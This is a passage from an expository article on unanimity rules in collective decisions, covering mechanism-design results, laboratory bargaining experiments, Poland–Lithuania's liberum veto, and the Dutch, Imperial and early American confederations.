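| 100 | 99.96% | 0.1% |

Unanimity worked much better in Buchanan's community of 1,000 because everyone there valued the facility equally. In the town of 100, about 50 people would veto a flat charge of €1. Charging people according to what the park is worth to them requires information they have a reason to hide. The subagents' contract could fail in the same way if it had many parties with private utilities.

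The calculation assumes that the town knows the odds. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (Kambhampati, 2026) studies a profit-seeking builder who does not know them and gives priority to the least profitable cases. The park costs €100 and is worth €240 if 80 of the 100 residents value it at €3 each. But if the builder always went ahead in such cases, each of the 80 would know that the park did not depend on their answer, so none of them would pay more than a resident who values it at nothing. Kambhampati's formula implies that under the builder's best plan, the park has at most a 0.03% chance of being built when 80 or fewer residents value it, and is certain to be built only if all 100 do.

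The park's cost grows in proportion to the population, but some projects' costs do not. *Strength in Numbers* (2021) analyses large groups without fixing how fast the cost grows. In the park example, no plan can raise more than about €12 on average from 100 residents, or €120 from 10,000. This is far too little for a park that costs €1 per resident, but because the amount that can be raised still grows with the population, a large enough town could pay for something with a fixed cost, such as a website.

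### Ways around hidden values

Mailath and Postlewaite's result also depends on people's values being unrelated, but those values often have a common cause. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, gives the example of factories that emit chlorofluorocarbons. When scientists found that these gases damage the ozone layer, many people's opinions of the factories were likely to change together. Pesendorfer shows that when values are related in this way, a large group can reach the efficient decision even though every member has a veto.

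Suppose a firm wants to run a polluting plant near 99 residents, each of whom would suffer either €1 of harm or none. The number who would suffer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. If the firm offers €1 to anyone who claims harm, all 99 will claim it and the firm will pay €99, although the expected harm is €49.50.

Pesendorfer's method makes each resident's payment depend on what the neighbours say. The firm could pay each resident €50 if all 99 claim harm, and otherwise pay nothing to those who claim it. A resident who would be harmed can infer that others probably would be too, and sees a 2% chance that everybody would be. The offer is therefore worth €1 to them on average, which exactly covers the harm. A resident who would not be harmed sees only a 0.02% chance that all the others would be, so a false claim is worth about one cent. The firm can pay that resident a cent to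 answer honestly, and its total bill averages €50.

Under the scheme, someone who suffers €1 of harm expects to receive nothing 98% of the time, and might well prefer to veto the plant. The firm must also pay €4,950 on the rare occasions when everyone claims harm. Pesendorfer's efficiency result requires the budget to balance only on average. He finds that if it must balance every time, large groups still have a positive chance of going ahead.

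A simpler solution for the park is to fence it and charge €2.50 for entry. Residents who value the park at €3 will pay, because they can no longer use it while claiming it is worth less to them. Half the town will pay, which raises an average of €1.25 per resident. This solution doesn't work for clean air or national defence, which people enjoy whether or not they pay.

The town could also change the reversion point. Suppose the law requires the town to build the park and charge everyone €1 unless all 100 residents agree otherwise. The town then gets a worthwhile park 99.96% of the time without any bargaining. But about half the residents pay €1 for something they do not want, and their vetoes cannot stop it.

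### Dividing a shrinking sum

Laboratory experiments mostly test Buchanan and Tullock's account of haggling. Participants usually divide a sum of money whose size they all know, and they can guess that the others want more of it. These experiments can measure how long agreement takes, but they leave out the hidden values that make groups fail in Mailath and Postlewaite's model.

In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (2013), Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg had 48 Oxford students bargain in groups of three, with each group dividing £20. In each round every member proposed a division, all three voted on each proposal, and a computer picked one proposal to count. If that proposal failed, the sum shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, and each played 15 times with changing partners.

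Selfish players who looked ahead would settle at once under either rule. If the first proposal fails, £18 remains and each player can expect a third of it, so an offer of £6 is enough to win a vote. The proposer would buy one vote and keep £14 under majority rule, or buy two and keep £8 under unanimity. But Buchanan and Tullock expected people with vetoes to bargain harder.

The students behaved more as Buchanan and Tullock expected. Under majority rule, 87% of first-round proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. Part of the difference arose because students refused offers of roughly £6, which should have been enough, 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. Refusal rates for higher offers did not differ between the rules.

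Miller and Vanberg suggest that refusing a proposal is safer with a veto, because the next proposer cannot leave out whoever refused. Under majority rule, more than three-quarters of the proposals in the last ten games gave one player nothing. Under unanimity, almost every proposal gave each player at least 30%.

Holding out did not gain the students much. In the 22 cases where someone refused and the proposal then counted, the refused offers averaged 28% of £20, or £5.60. The next offers to the same people averaged 32% of £18, or £5.76, so they gained 16p while the group lost £2. Most first proposals passed even under unanimity, so groups lost an average of only about 60p per game from first-round failures, compared with 26p under majority rule. Many people would accept losing an extra 34p between three of them to be sure that nobody goes home with nothing.

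### Larger groups and repeated ballots

Buchanan and Tullock also thought that unanimity would become relatively more costly as groups grew. In a second experiment, Miller and Vanberg (*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, 2014) compared groups of three dividing £20 with groups of seven dividing £50. This time the sum halved each time a proposal failed. The table shows how often first-round proposals passed.

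| | Groups of 3 | Groups of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

Large groups failed more often than small ones under both rules, and groups of both sizes failed more often under unanimity. But the gap between the rules narrowed from 14 percentage points in the small groups to eight in the large ones, whereas Buchanan and Tullock had predicted that it would widen.

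The experiment also did not confirm that a veto makes individuals tougher. In groups of seven, players who were offered some money but less than an equal share accepted 75% of the time under unanimity and 51% under majority rule. Overall, after accounting for what each proposal offered, Miller and Vanberg found no reliable effect of the rule on how people voted.

Unanimity still caused delay because it needs so many acceptances. In groups of seven, each of the other six players accepted 91% of proposals under unanimity. If their votes had been independent, all six would have accepted only 57% of the time. They did so 67% of the time, presumably because several players refused the same greedy proposals. Under unanimity, proposers also asked for more in larger groups, averaging 1.28 times an equal share in groups of seven and 1.07 times in groups of three.

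These players had to agree only on how to divide money. Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, also let the decision affect how much money there was. They divided 288 participants in Cologne into groups of three, with four groups to a community. In each of 15 rounds, every group received 20 points and voted on how many to contribute to a community project. Each point contributed paid half a point to each of the four groups. The community therefore earned most if every group contributed everything, but each group earned most by keeping its points while the others contributed theirs.

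Members voted by naming a number, without talking, until enough of them named the same one. Groups needed an average of 5.69 ballots per decision under unanimity and 1.73 under majority rule. Over the first 12 rounds, unanimity groups contributed an average of 11.48 points, compared with 14.33 for majority-rule groups. With four groups in the project, those averages meant an income of 31.48 points under unanimity, about 8% less than the 34.33 under majority rule.

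The difference in ballots is much too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for the difference in contributions is weaker (p = 0.089). Glassmann and Sauermann think majority rule moved a group towards what its middle member wanted, while unanimity gave more influence to the member who wanted to contribute least.

They take the result as evidence against Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity leads to better outcomes if decision costs are set aside. But the vetoes worked only within each group of three, while the temptation to free-ride arose between groups. Under Wicksell's proposal, all 12 members of a community would have voted on a single plan covering all four contributions, which would have removed that temptation.

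Another experiment gives stronger support to majority rule. Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, had committees choose a point on a plane, as a council might when setting spending on both roads and parks. Majority rule reached a Pareto-optimal outcome more quickly and was more likely to end at one. Committees moved away from such outcomes at the same rate under both rules, although in theory a majority can abandon one for a worse outcome at somebody's expense. The experiment supports Dougherty and Edward's earlier argument that unanimity makes improvements hard to find because each has to suit everybody.

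### When waiting can pay

In Miller and Vanberg's experiments, every refusal destroyed money. In many real negotiations, the gain from an agreement may instead grow while the parties wait. The creditors of a bankrupt company, for instance, may do better to wait for its business to recover than to divide what it is worth now.

Eraslan and Merlo worked out in 2002 how this affects the two rules. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2020), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested the theory on 288 students in San Diego. Groups of three started with $24 to divide. If they did not agree, there was a 20% chance that the game ended and they got nothing. Otherwise they moved to another round with a new budget. In one version the budget was always $24. In the second it was equally likely to be $24 or $48, and in the third $24 or $96. Each version was run under both voting rules, which made six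 treatments.

In the second version, the next budget averages $36. Allowing for the 20% risk, waiting one more round is worth $28.80 to the group, or $9.60 per member, so the group should not settle for $24. Under majority rule, a proposer can offer $9.60 to one partner and keep $14.40, which is more than the proposer can expect from waiting. The two of them settle too early, at the third member's expense. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay $9.60 to each of the other two and would keep only $4.80, so he or she prefers to wait. In the third version, waiting is so valuable that the proposer should wait under either rule.

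| Possible later budgets | Rule | Average paid out | Settled for $24 | Ended with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24 | Majority | $23.63 | 98% | 2% |
| $24 | Unanimity | $22.75 | 95% | 5% |
| $24 or $48 | Majority | $26.50 | 59% | 15% |
| $24 or $48 | Unanimity | $26.13 | 31% | 30% |
| $24 or $96 | Majority | $47.13 | 38% | 22% |
| $24 or $96 | Unanimity | $56.25 | 9% | 34% |

Average payouts differed clearly only in the third version, where groups earned about $9 more under unanimity than under majority rule. In the second version, unanimity groups held out for the larger budget more often, but some games ended before it came, and those losses offset the gains. A group that disliked risk might have preferred majority rule in that version, although the difference in how often games ended with nothing could be due to chance.

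The vetoes worked mainly by blocking proposals to divide the money too early. When someone in the third version proposed dividing the $24, the others rejected the proposal 68% of the time under unanimity and 15% under majority rule. Often a single vote decided the outcome. Unanimity groups accepted only 35% of proposals to split the $24 equally, compared with 97% when no larger budget was possible, so unequal shares don't explain the rejections. Agranov and colleagues suspect that members under majority rule accepted too early because they feared that the next proposer would leave them out.

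Miller and Vanberg's first experiment showed the same fear, but there it helped the group by producing a quick agreement before the money shrank. Both studies found that people with vetoes reject early deals more often. This loses money if the deal will only get worse, but gains money if a much better one is likely. Once the large budget arrived in the San Diego experiment, unanimity groups had no reason to keep waiting, and they did not reject proposals to divide it significantly more often than majority groups did.

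The same may be true of projects that take years to pay off. Agranov and colleagues cite an experiment by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey in which groups chose repeatedly between private spending and public investment. Unanimity led to more investment in the long run than majority rule did.

### Talking before the vote

The San Diego groups could also chat freely before each proposal, whereas Miller and Vanberg's students had no way to explain a refusal or say what they would accept. This may be why delay was so rare in San Diego when the budget was fixed. Agranov and colleagues describe an earlier study by Agranov and Tergiman in which groups under unanimity often wasted money through delay when members could not communicate. The delays disappeared when members could negotiate before the proposal.

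Players in those experiments lost nothing by chatting, but outside the laboratory negotiation takes time that people could spend on other things. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication*, Merkel and Vanberg (2020) made talking risky by having each second of it increase the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. If it did, each player received a fixed sum, and the total was less than the group could have shared.

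Unanimity led to more talk and more breakdowns than majority rule only when the players would get different fixed sums if bargaining failed. A likely reason is that players with equal sums can see at once that an equal split is fair. If one player would get £8 from a breakdown and another £2, the first can argue for a larger share and the second for equal shares. Buchanan and Tullock expected more stubborn bargaining in divided groups, and these groups were divided only by what each member would get without a deal.

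### Bargaining over pollution and oil

Outside the laboratory, economists often discuss this question as a test of the Coase theorem, which holds that people will bargain to an efficient outcome if bargaining costs are negligible. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021) reviewed the evidence on real environmental problems. They describe environmental economists as divided over how useful the theorem is in practice. Most of the textbooks they cite stress its restrictive assumptions, but three present bargaining over clearly assigned property rights as a workable policy.

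Buchanan and Tullock's oil field example in *The Rule of Unanimity* shows why the assumptions matter. Many owners hold drilling rights to the same underground pool, and each one's pumping leaves less for the rest. All could gain from a limit on drilling, but they disagree about what it should be. An owner with unusually modern equipment, for example, may want a different limit than most owners do.

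The owners can avoid the race by letting one company run the whole field and sharing the income, an arrangement called unitization. They then have to agree on what each tract is worth. As in the town with the park, owners may know things about their own tracts that others do not, and all have a reason to exaggerate. An owner who stays out may even gain by continuing to pump while the others hold back. But the tracts lie over the same pool, so one owner's drilling results provide some information about the neighbours' land, and Pesendorfer's more hopeful analysis may apply.

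Many American oil states have laws that let a large majority of a field's owners bring the rest into a joint operation, while Texas has long relied on voluntary agreement. A majority law prevents a single holdout from keeping the field divided, but it also takes away the power to block from an owner whose tract the others have undervalued.

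## The liberum veto in Poland–Lithuania

The liberum veto allowed any noble deputy in the parliament of Poland–Lithuania to say "I do not allow it" and undo every agreement reached in that session. Poland–Lithuania was among the largest states in Europe, and from 1573 its nobles, perhaps a tenth of the population, elected its kings. Russia, Prussia and Austria took part of its territory in 1772 and the last of it in 1795. Many historians blame the liberum veto for these losses.

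### One package of laws

Czapliński's *Das Problem der Einstimmigkeit im polnischen Sejm im 17. Jahrhundert* describes the parliament, or Sejm, as consisting of the king, a Senate of about 150 members and a chamber of about 190 deputies. Local assemblies of nobles elected the deputies and gave them instructions. Some instructions left a deputy free to accept the king's proposals, while others told him to refuse unless the king met certain conditions. Czapliński compares the deputies to delegates at the United Nations. Each spoke for his province, so the others did not feel entitled to outvote him.

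The king assented to all of a session's laws together, at the end. If the session broke up first, none took effect, not even those that everyone had accepted. A session normally lasted six weeks, and extending it required unanimous consent. In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused an extension. Earlier Sejms had also dispersed without result (Dąbrowski 2003, *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*), but this time the objector was alone and the chamber respected his refusal. In 1669 the veto became one of the state's fundamental laws.

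Passing each session's laws as a single package made each veto far more destructive. Suppose a session considers ten bills, and each has an independent 2% chance that a deputy will refuse to give way on it. If a veto stopped only the bill in question, the session would lose 0.2 bills on average. If any veto stops all ten, the session fails 18% of the time and loses 1.8 bills on average, nine times as many. The risk of failure rises with the number of bills, reaching 45% with 30 bills.

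Passing laws as a package should also discourage vetoes, because a deputy who blocks one law loses all the others he wanted. But this deters only people who want something from the session, and some nobles were well served when nothing passed. The state had few permanent taxes, so each successful Sejm voted a new general tax. If the Sejm failed, the king had to ask every local assembly for taxes separately. According to an essay in Teologia Polityczna, a Sejm broken up during a war could not vote taxes for the army.

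Before 1652 the rule had worked more like consensus. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, writes that deputies who remained unconvinced often fell silent to avoid obstructing the rest. The majority could also resort to threats, as in 1655, when a deputy shouted that nobody who cast a veto would leave the chamber alive and the others answered "Amen".

Every deputy had the same formal right to protest, but he needed powerful friends to use it. In *Liberum veto*, on ldkistorija.lt, the historian Mindaugas Šapoka describes how supporters hurried a protesting deputy out of the hall while the majority searched the city for him and posted guards at the gates. If he came from an unimportant district, the other deputies might pretend not to hear him.

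### The record of failed sessions

| Period | Sejms | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1587–1632 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| 1632–1648 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 1648–1668 | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| 1669–1673 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 1674–1696 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| 1697–1762 | 37 | 25 | 68% |

The first five rows are Zielińska's counts for successive reigns, and the last is from Lukowski's *Towards Partition* (1985). Czapliński gives nine failures in 56 sessions up to 1648 and 17 in 44 from then until 1696. His failure counts match Zielińska's, but he counts ten more sessions in total, perhaps because he includes those held between reigns. The extra sessions lower the failure rate for the second period from 45% to 39%.

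Historians agree less about the eighteenth century. Lukowski attributes 16 of the 25 failures to a formal veto and nine to filibustering or procedural difficulties. Jędruch, another historian of the Sejm, counted 28 terminated sessions in almost the same years. Some sessions failed without a formal veto, but filibustering was so effective largely because one refusal could prevent an extension. Under Augustus III (reigned 1733–1763), only the session of 1736 passed any laws.

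### The price of one vote

Experienced deputies knew that majority voting was quicker. According to Czapliński, they kept unanimity chiefly because they saw each deputy as the agent of his province, but also because they feared the king, who could buy a majority with titles, pensions and cheap leases on royal land. He could hardly buy everyone, and they trusted that a few honest men would always resist. When Sigismund III urged the nobles in 1606 to conclude the Sejm despite individual objections, some of them revolted. His army won, but he dropped the reform.

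The nobles' veto made it far cheaper to bribe deputies to block a law than to pass one. Suppose that a tax reform would be worth 100 ducats to each of 190 deputies, and that a neighbouring power would pay up to 5,000 ducats to stop it. Under majority rule, the power would have to bribe 95 deputies at slightly over 100 ducats each, or about 9,500 in all, which is more than it would pay. Under unanimity, it would need to bribe only one. The other 189 could outbid it for his vote, but it could then approach the next deputy, and all of them would learn that they could make money by threatening to take a bribe. The contract that Wentworth and Lorell expect veto-holding subagents to sign is vulnerable in the same way if an outsider profits from their deadlock.

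Kosińska's *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej* puts Russia's actual budget for bribes at about 20,000 roubles, or 10,000 ducats, in years when a Sejm met, plus furs and jewels to give away. It lists failed attempts at bribery in 1718, 1724 and 1726. It also describes a series of treaties, beginning in 1720, in which Russia and Prussia agreed to keep the Polish constitution unchanged. Jędruch attributed 11 of the broken sessions to Russia and seven each to Prussia and France.

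The other buyers were the magnates, the richest nobles, who had deputies among their clients and often dictated the instructions of local assemblies. Perłakowski (2021), in *Between Liberty and Crisis*, follows the attempts to enlarge the army and reform taxation at five sessions of the Sejm between 1738 and 1748, all of which failed. Russia was behind the collapse of the 1744 session, and the 1746 session ended after deputies objected to continuing by candlelight. Even the Czartoryski family, who had led the campaign for reform, broke up the Sejm of 1754 because they had profited from the division of a great estate and feared the Sejm would overturn it. Lukowski argues that the veto could become so common only because the magnate factions were roughly equal in strength.

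### What the failures did to trade

The economic historian Mikołaj Malinowski used rye prices to estimate the economic cost of the liberum veto. Merchants narrow price gaps between cities by buying grain where it is cheap and selling it where it fetches more, so a wide, lasting gap suggests that trade between the cities is expensive. Malinowski collected yearly prices from six cities, including Gdańsk, Warsaw and Cracow, for 1505 to 1772. For each year he also counted the days that successful Sejms sat and how many of eight areas of economic law they regulated, such as taxes, tolls, coinage and measures.

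Malinowski compared these cities with four in the Holy Roman Empire, whose parliament sat permanently from 1663. After the 1660s, price gaps in Poland widened relative to those in the Empire. In the yearly figures, each additional day of a successful Sejm was associated with gaps about 0.7% smaller the following year. He multiplied this by 50 days, a typical session, to get a reduction of about 35%, though compounding the daily effect gives nearer 30%. In separate estimates, each additional area of regulation was associated with gaps 6% to 9% smaller, but this overlaps with the effect of the session. The evidence was most consistent for uniform taxes and standard measures.

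Bad times might have disrupted both the Sejm and the grain trade, so Malinowski controlled for war deaths, temperature, wages and interest rates. He also found no connection between the price of rye and the use of the veto. Vetoes were more common towards the end of a king's reign, when the dispute over how to choose his successor revived. When Malinowski predicted the Sejm's activity from this timing alone, he still found that an active Sejm narrowed the gaps.

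These checks help, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the veto. The Empire's parliament grew stronger just as Poland's grew weaker, so the comparison across the 1660s measures both changes. The test based on the timing of reigns is fair only if an ageing king did not disrupt trade in other ways. Sessions may also have succeeded because the magnates were temporarily at peace, which would have helped merchants whatever laws were passed. The evidence that a working parliament made trade cheaper is good, but the 35% figure is less certain.

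### Religious peace and the defence of liberty

The economist Dalibor Rohac has argued that the veto secured religious peace in a divided country. Buchanan and Tullock's theory may explain how. A law against one's religion threatens an external cost large enough to justify heavy decision costs, so a Protestant noble in a mostly Catholic chamber had good reason to want a veto over such laws. Two episodes fit this account. Czapliński reports that Sigismund III's intolerance towards Protestants, who were still numerous, contributed to the defeat of his reform in 1606. The Sejm of 1717 restricted the rights of religious dissenters in an exceptional one-day session that gave deputies little chance to use the veto.

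But a veto over laws about religion would have been enough to protect a religious minority, without letting one deputy cancel the army's taxes in a dispute over an estate. Toleration was also well established by 1573, long before a single deputy could end a session, and the pretexts that Perłakowski records for breaking up eighteenth-century Sejms mostly concern offices, army commands and property. Rohac's argument therefore supports the older practice of consensus better than it supports the single-deputy veto that replaced it.

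Most nobles who defended the veto spoke of liberty. Stanisław Dunin Karwicki called it a pillar of noble freedom, without which Polish nobles would be no better off than those under absolute kings. Yet he wanted to restrict the veto severely and abolish the right to break up sessions (Grzeskowiak 2004).

In 1766 Michał Wielhorski told the Sejm that the nobles' declining morals, not the veto, were to blame for its troubles. He later went to Paris as the envoy of nobles who had rebelled against the king and Russian influence, and asked the philosophers Gabriel Bonnot de Mably and Jean-Jacques Rousseau how to reform the Polish state. Salczyński (2026), in *Instytucja liberum veto w perspektywie francusko-polskiej*, compares their advice with Wielhorski's own book of 1775, in which he reversed his earlier view, calling the Sejm dead and blaming the veto. Wielhorski reasoned that if Poland's enemies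 valued the veto as a chain, a free Poland had to remove or limit it. He proposed that a veto should stop only the bill at issue, and only if the local assemblies had not had a chance to discuss it.

Mably thought that no reform could succeed while the veto survived, because it let any citizen act as a despot over the whole nation. Since he also knew how attached the nobles were to it, he proposed that an objection should need the support of one thirty-third of the deputies, or about six, and should neither end the session nor cancel its earlier decisions. He hoped that the veto would then fall out of use.

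Rousseau was more sympathetic. He considered the veto sound in itself, but thought that abuse had turned it from a guarantee of liberty into an instrument of oppression. He would have kept it for a few fundamental laws, on the principle that a nation should be able to repeal a law by the same procedure it used to make it. He also imagined trying any deputy who single-handedly defeated an almost unanimous measure before a special court, which would have six months to either condemn him to death or honour him for life.

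The court would have made it very dangerous to cast a veto for a bribe, though it might also have frightened off the honest objectors whom the rule existed to protect. In *Considerations on the Government of Poland*, Rousseau also advised counting votes by deputy rather than by province, partly because counting by province would let corrupters know whom to approach.

### Cause or symptom

The unanimity rule alone cannot explain why the failure rate rose from 16% to 68%, because the rule was in force throughout. The rise followed the mid-seventeenth-century wars, which impoverished lesser nobles and left many of them dependent on magnates. Strong magnates would have caused trouble under majority rule too, but they would have had to win votes or fight.

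Serfdom is less closely tied to the veto. Malinowski suggests that landlords could demand more from their peasants because the central state was too weak to restrain them. But the Sejm represented those same landlords, so a more active Sejm would probably not have done much for the peasants. The small army, however, was partly a result of the veto, because failed sessions repeatedly blocked the taxes and reforms needed to enlarge it.

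The strength of Poland's neighbours is the hardest explanation to set aside. Russia installed Augustus III by force in the 1730s. When reformers curbed the veto in 1764, Russia imposed a treaty that restored it. In 1773, the deputy Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop the Sejm from approving the first partition, but Russia insisted that the others ignore his protest, so the veto gave no protection when it was most clearly needed.

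Russia might well have invaded if the Poles had abolished the veto earlier. Šapoka doubts that abolition would have saved the state, since it would not have immediately created an effective parliament and the Sejm might have used its new power to weaken the king further. Still, Russia and Prussia spent decades defending the rule, which suggests that they expected Poland to be harder to control without it and saw the veto as an easier means of control than war.

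The constitution of 3 May 1791 abolished the liberum veto. Russian troops invaded the next year, and by 1795 the state no longer existed. Reformers had little more than a year under majority rule to rebuild an army and a tax system that had been weak for generations, so the defeat is almost no evidence of how well majority rule would have worked, and it doesn't show that the veto had been harmless. The reform shows that a nobility could give up its veto, but this one did so only after losing territory, and in a confederated session, which decided by majority vote.

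## Three confederations: the Dutch Republic, the Holy Roman Empire and the early United States

The United States, the Dutch Republic and the Holy Roman Empire were all unions whose members kept much of their independence, but they required unanimity for different things. In December 1787, in a series of essays urging New York to ratify the proposed Constitution of the United States, James Madison and Alexander Hamilton used foreign governments as warnings. In *The Federalist 20*, they used the Dutch Republic. Three days later, in *The Federalist 22*, Hamilton compared the American Congress to a Polish Diet, where a single vote could stop all business. Poland abolished this rule, the liberum veto, less than four years later.

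| | Dutch Republic | Holy Roman Empire after 1648 | United States, 1781–1789 |
|---|---|---|---|
| War and peace | All seven provinces | Majorities within the diet's colleges, plus the emperor | Nine of 13 states |
| Common taxes | All seven provinces | The same, though some outvoted members disputed it | Nine states could request money, but each decided whether to pay |
| Religion | Each province for itself | Protestants and Catholics had to agree | Each state for itself |
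| Changing the founding agreement | All seven provinces | No single founding agreement | All 13 states |

### Unanimity among the Dutch provinces

The Dutch Republic grew out of the Union of Utrecht, a defensive alliance of 1579 against the king of Spain. Kossmann and Mellink's *Texts concerning the Revolt of the Netherlands* (1974) prints the treaty in English. Article 9 let a majority of provinces decide ordinary business but required all of them to consent to war, peace, armistices and common taxes. Changes to the treaty also required unanimous consent. According to UMass Dartmouth's *The Union of Utrecht* (2016), the provinces remained sovereign but had no right to secede.

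The treaty included a procedure for deadlocks. Provinces that could not agree on war, peace or taxes had to submit the dispute to the stadholders, the provinces' governors and military commanders, and accept their ruling. If the stadholders disagreed, they could call in impartial advisers. A province also could not block a decision by staying away. On very important matters, an absent province received a second summons and lost its vote if it ignored it.

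The provinces' deputies in the States General settled few important questions on the spot. They referred most of them back to their provincial assemblies, whose members consulted the towns they represented. Madison and Hamilton wrote that the towns as well as the provinces had to be unanimous, and that foreign ambassadors used the delay to lobby each one separately. In 1726 this lobbying delayed a treaty for a year. The stadholders could sometimes break a deadlock, but most provinces left the office vacant from 1650 to 1672 and again from 1702 to 1747.

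### How Holland got its way

The Union of Utrecht called for uniform duties on goods such as beer, salt and cattle, but the provinces never introduced them. Instead they agreed on a common budget each year, mostly for defence, and each paid a fixed share of it from whatever taxes it chose. From 1616 Holland's share was about 58.3%. Friesland came next with 11.7%, and Overijssel paid the least, 3.6%. Cutting one province's share meant raising another's, and that province could veto the change, so the shares hardly changed until 1792.

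When some provinces were slow to agree, the others often paid their own shares and went ahead, then tried to recover the missing shares. Madison and Hamilton thought this worked because Holland was so rich. If Overijssel paid nothing, Holland could cover the gap by adding about 6% to its own payment. They wrote that the union had more than once collected arrears "at the point of bayonet".

Holland could also act alone by refusing to pay. Each province had one vote, but Holland paid more than half the taxes. In 1650, after the peace with Spain, it wanted a smaller army and dismissed troops on its own payroll without the other provinces' consent. The stadholder William II arrested six of its politicians and marched on Amsterdam.

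The States General sometimes broke the rule. It made peace with Spain in 1648 without Zeeland's consent. Madison and Hamilton also mention a treaty that the deputies signed without authority, "at the risk of their heads." They date the treaty to 1688, but they probably meant the 1668 alliance with England, which took only days to negotiate.

### Was the Dutch Republic a failure?

When Madison and Hamilton described the Republic as weak, quarrelsome and in constant danger, the Union of Utrecht was 208 years old. Its members had won independence from Spain, fought wars against England and France, and built one of the richest economies in the world. The American Congress was in debt to Dutch lenders. Johnson, in *Impost Begat Convention*, argues that Congress needed its own tax mainly to keep paying them, because it expected to need another loan in the next war.

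Holland's trade produced much of the Republic's wealth, and that wealth helped to make the unanimity rule workable, so the Republic's success is not evidence that unanimity made it rich. Madison and Hamilton partly conceded this when they attributed the union's survival to the stadholders' influence, Holland's riches and the pressure of dangerous neighbours. But they were writing to win votes for a stronger American government, and they treated every evasion of the rule as a sign of failure, although the Dutch also relied on these evasions to get things done.

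They were more justified in complaining that the Dutch could not reform their constitution. Four special assemblies had tried and failed. Prussian troops invaded in 1787, and a French army ended the old Republic in 1795. The provinces kept their sovereignty until a new constitution abolished it in 1798.

### The Empire's diet voted by majority

No individual prince could block a decision of the Holy Roman Empire's parliament, the imperial diet, although people often picture the Empire as another state paralysed by vetoes. The diet had three colleges, one each for the electors (the princes who chose the emperor), the other princes and the self-governing cities. Each college normally decided by majority. The electors and princes then had to reconcile their decisions and seek the cities' agreement, and the emperor had to approve the result. The Empire therefore had a few collective veto players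 instead of hundreds of individual ones.

The diet could reach decisions under this system. In 1681 it settled how many soldiers each region would supply to a joint army of 40,000, and it voted for war against France in 1689 and 1702. Getting members to obey was harder. Bavaria and Cologne fought on the French side in the second war. The peace treaties of 1648 had also left open whether a majority could make the minority pay taxes.

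The main exception to majority voting concerned religion. Catholics had a lasting majority among the electors and princes, so Protestants could expect to lose any religious dispute that went to a vote. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 therefore let the diet divide into a Protestant body and a Catholic one, a procedure called *itio in partes* ("going into parts"). The two bodies deliberated separately and had to settle the matter by agreement.

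This gave a veto to each side but not to each member. A Protestant prince with a private grievance had to persuade the other Protestants to take it up, whereas a Polish deputy could act alone. The arrangement also left majority voting in place for most other business.

The two sides still had to agree on what counted as religious, and Protestants interpreted the word broadly. In 1757 a majority of the diet voted to send an army against the Protestant king Frederick II of Prussia, who had invaded Saxony. When his opponents then tried to outlaw him, the Protestant members claimed the right to deliberate separately, and the attempt failed. But the diet formally divided only a handful of times before the Empire ended in 1806. The threat of division was usually enough to make members compromise or leave a dispute unsettled.

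Nineteenth-century German nationalists blamed the Empire for holding back a strong national state. Since the Second World War, historians including Karl Otmar von Aretin, Joachim Whaley and Peter H. Wilson have judged it more favourably, because it protected small territories from large ones and gave them courts in which to settle disputes. Barbara Stollberg-Rilinger is more sceptical, arguing that the Empire's elaborate ceremonies often hid conflicts its members had never resolved.

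American critics at the time also complained about the Empire, though not mainly about unanimity. In *The Federalist 19*, Madison and Hamilton objected chiefly that the Empire could not control its own members. Hamilton quoted a complaint from an encyclopedia that tolls charged by the many German princes made the country's rivers almost useless for trade. The tolls did burden trade, but Malinowski's rye prices suggest that markets in the Empire fared better than Poland's after the 1660s.

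### Nine states or thirteen

The Articles of Confederation, which governed the United States from 1781 to 1789, gave each state one vote in Congress. Macmillan's *Confederation and Taxation* explains that routine decisions needed the votes of seven of the 13 states, and major ones, such as declaring war, needed nine. Adopting or amending the Articles required the approval of all 13 state legislatures. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Articles of Confederation* argues that this unanimity requirement was less unrealistic than it may sound, because the colonists had long experience of reaching broad agreement through covenants and compacts.

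The first test of the unanimity rule delayed the Articles for two years. Twelve states had ratified them by February 1779, but Maryland refused because it resented Virginia's claims to western land, according to Teaching American History's *Articles of Confederation*. Virginia and other states eventually gave up western claims to the national government. Maryland's veto thus helped make the land a shared asset, and the delay did limited harm because Congress was already working under the unratified Articles.

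The nine-state rule was stricter than it looked because a state that stayed away had the same effect as one that voted no. Five states could block a measure if all 13 attended, but two could if ten attended, and one could if only nine did. Hamilton meant this when he compared Congress to a Polish Diet. The Dutch had guarded against the problem in 1579 by taking away the votes of provinces that ignored a second summons.

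Hamilton also pointed out that the high quota did not guarantee majority support. He listed nine states that together had less than half the country's people, so Congress could adopt a measure that most Americans opposed. He wrote of requiring more than a majority of states that "what at first sight may seem a remedy, is in reality a poison". He argued that when something has to be done, the majority will accept the minority's terms to get any decision at all, though this argument is weaker when doing nothing is tolerable.

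### Two vetoes of an import duty

Congress had no power to tax, so in February 1781 it asked the states for the right to collect a 5% duty on imports, known as the impost, to pay its war debts. Rhode Island was the only state to withhold its consent. According to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (2023), some Rhode Islanders opposed the duty because they feared it would make Congress independent of the states, and others because they did not want to pay the full value of debts that speculators had bought cheaply. The state's lower house rejected the proposal unanimously on 1 November 1782, according to the Center's chronology. Virginia then withdrew its own consent.

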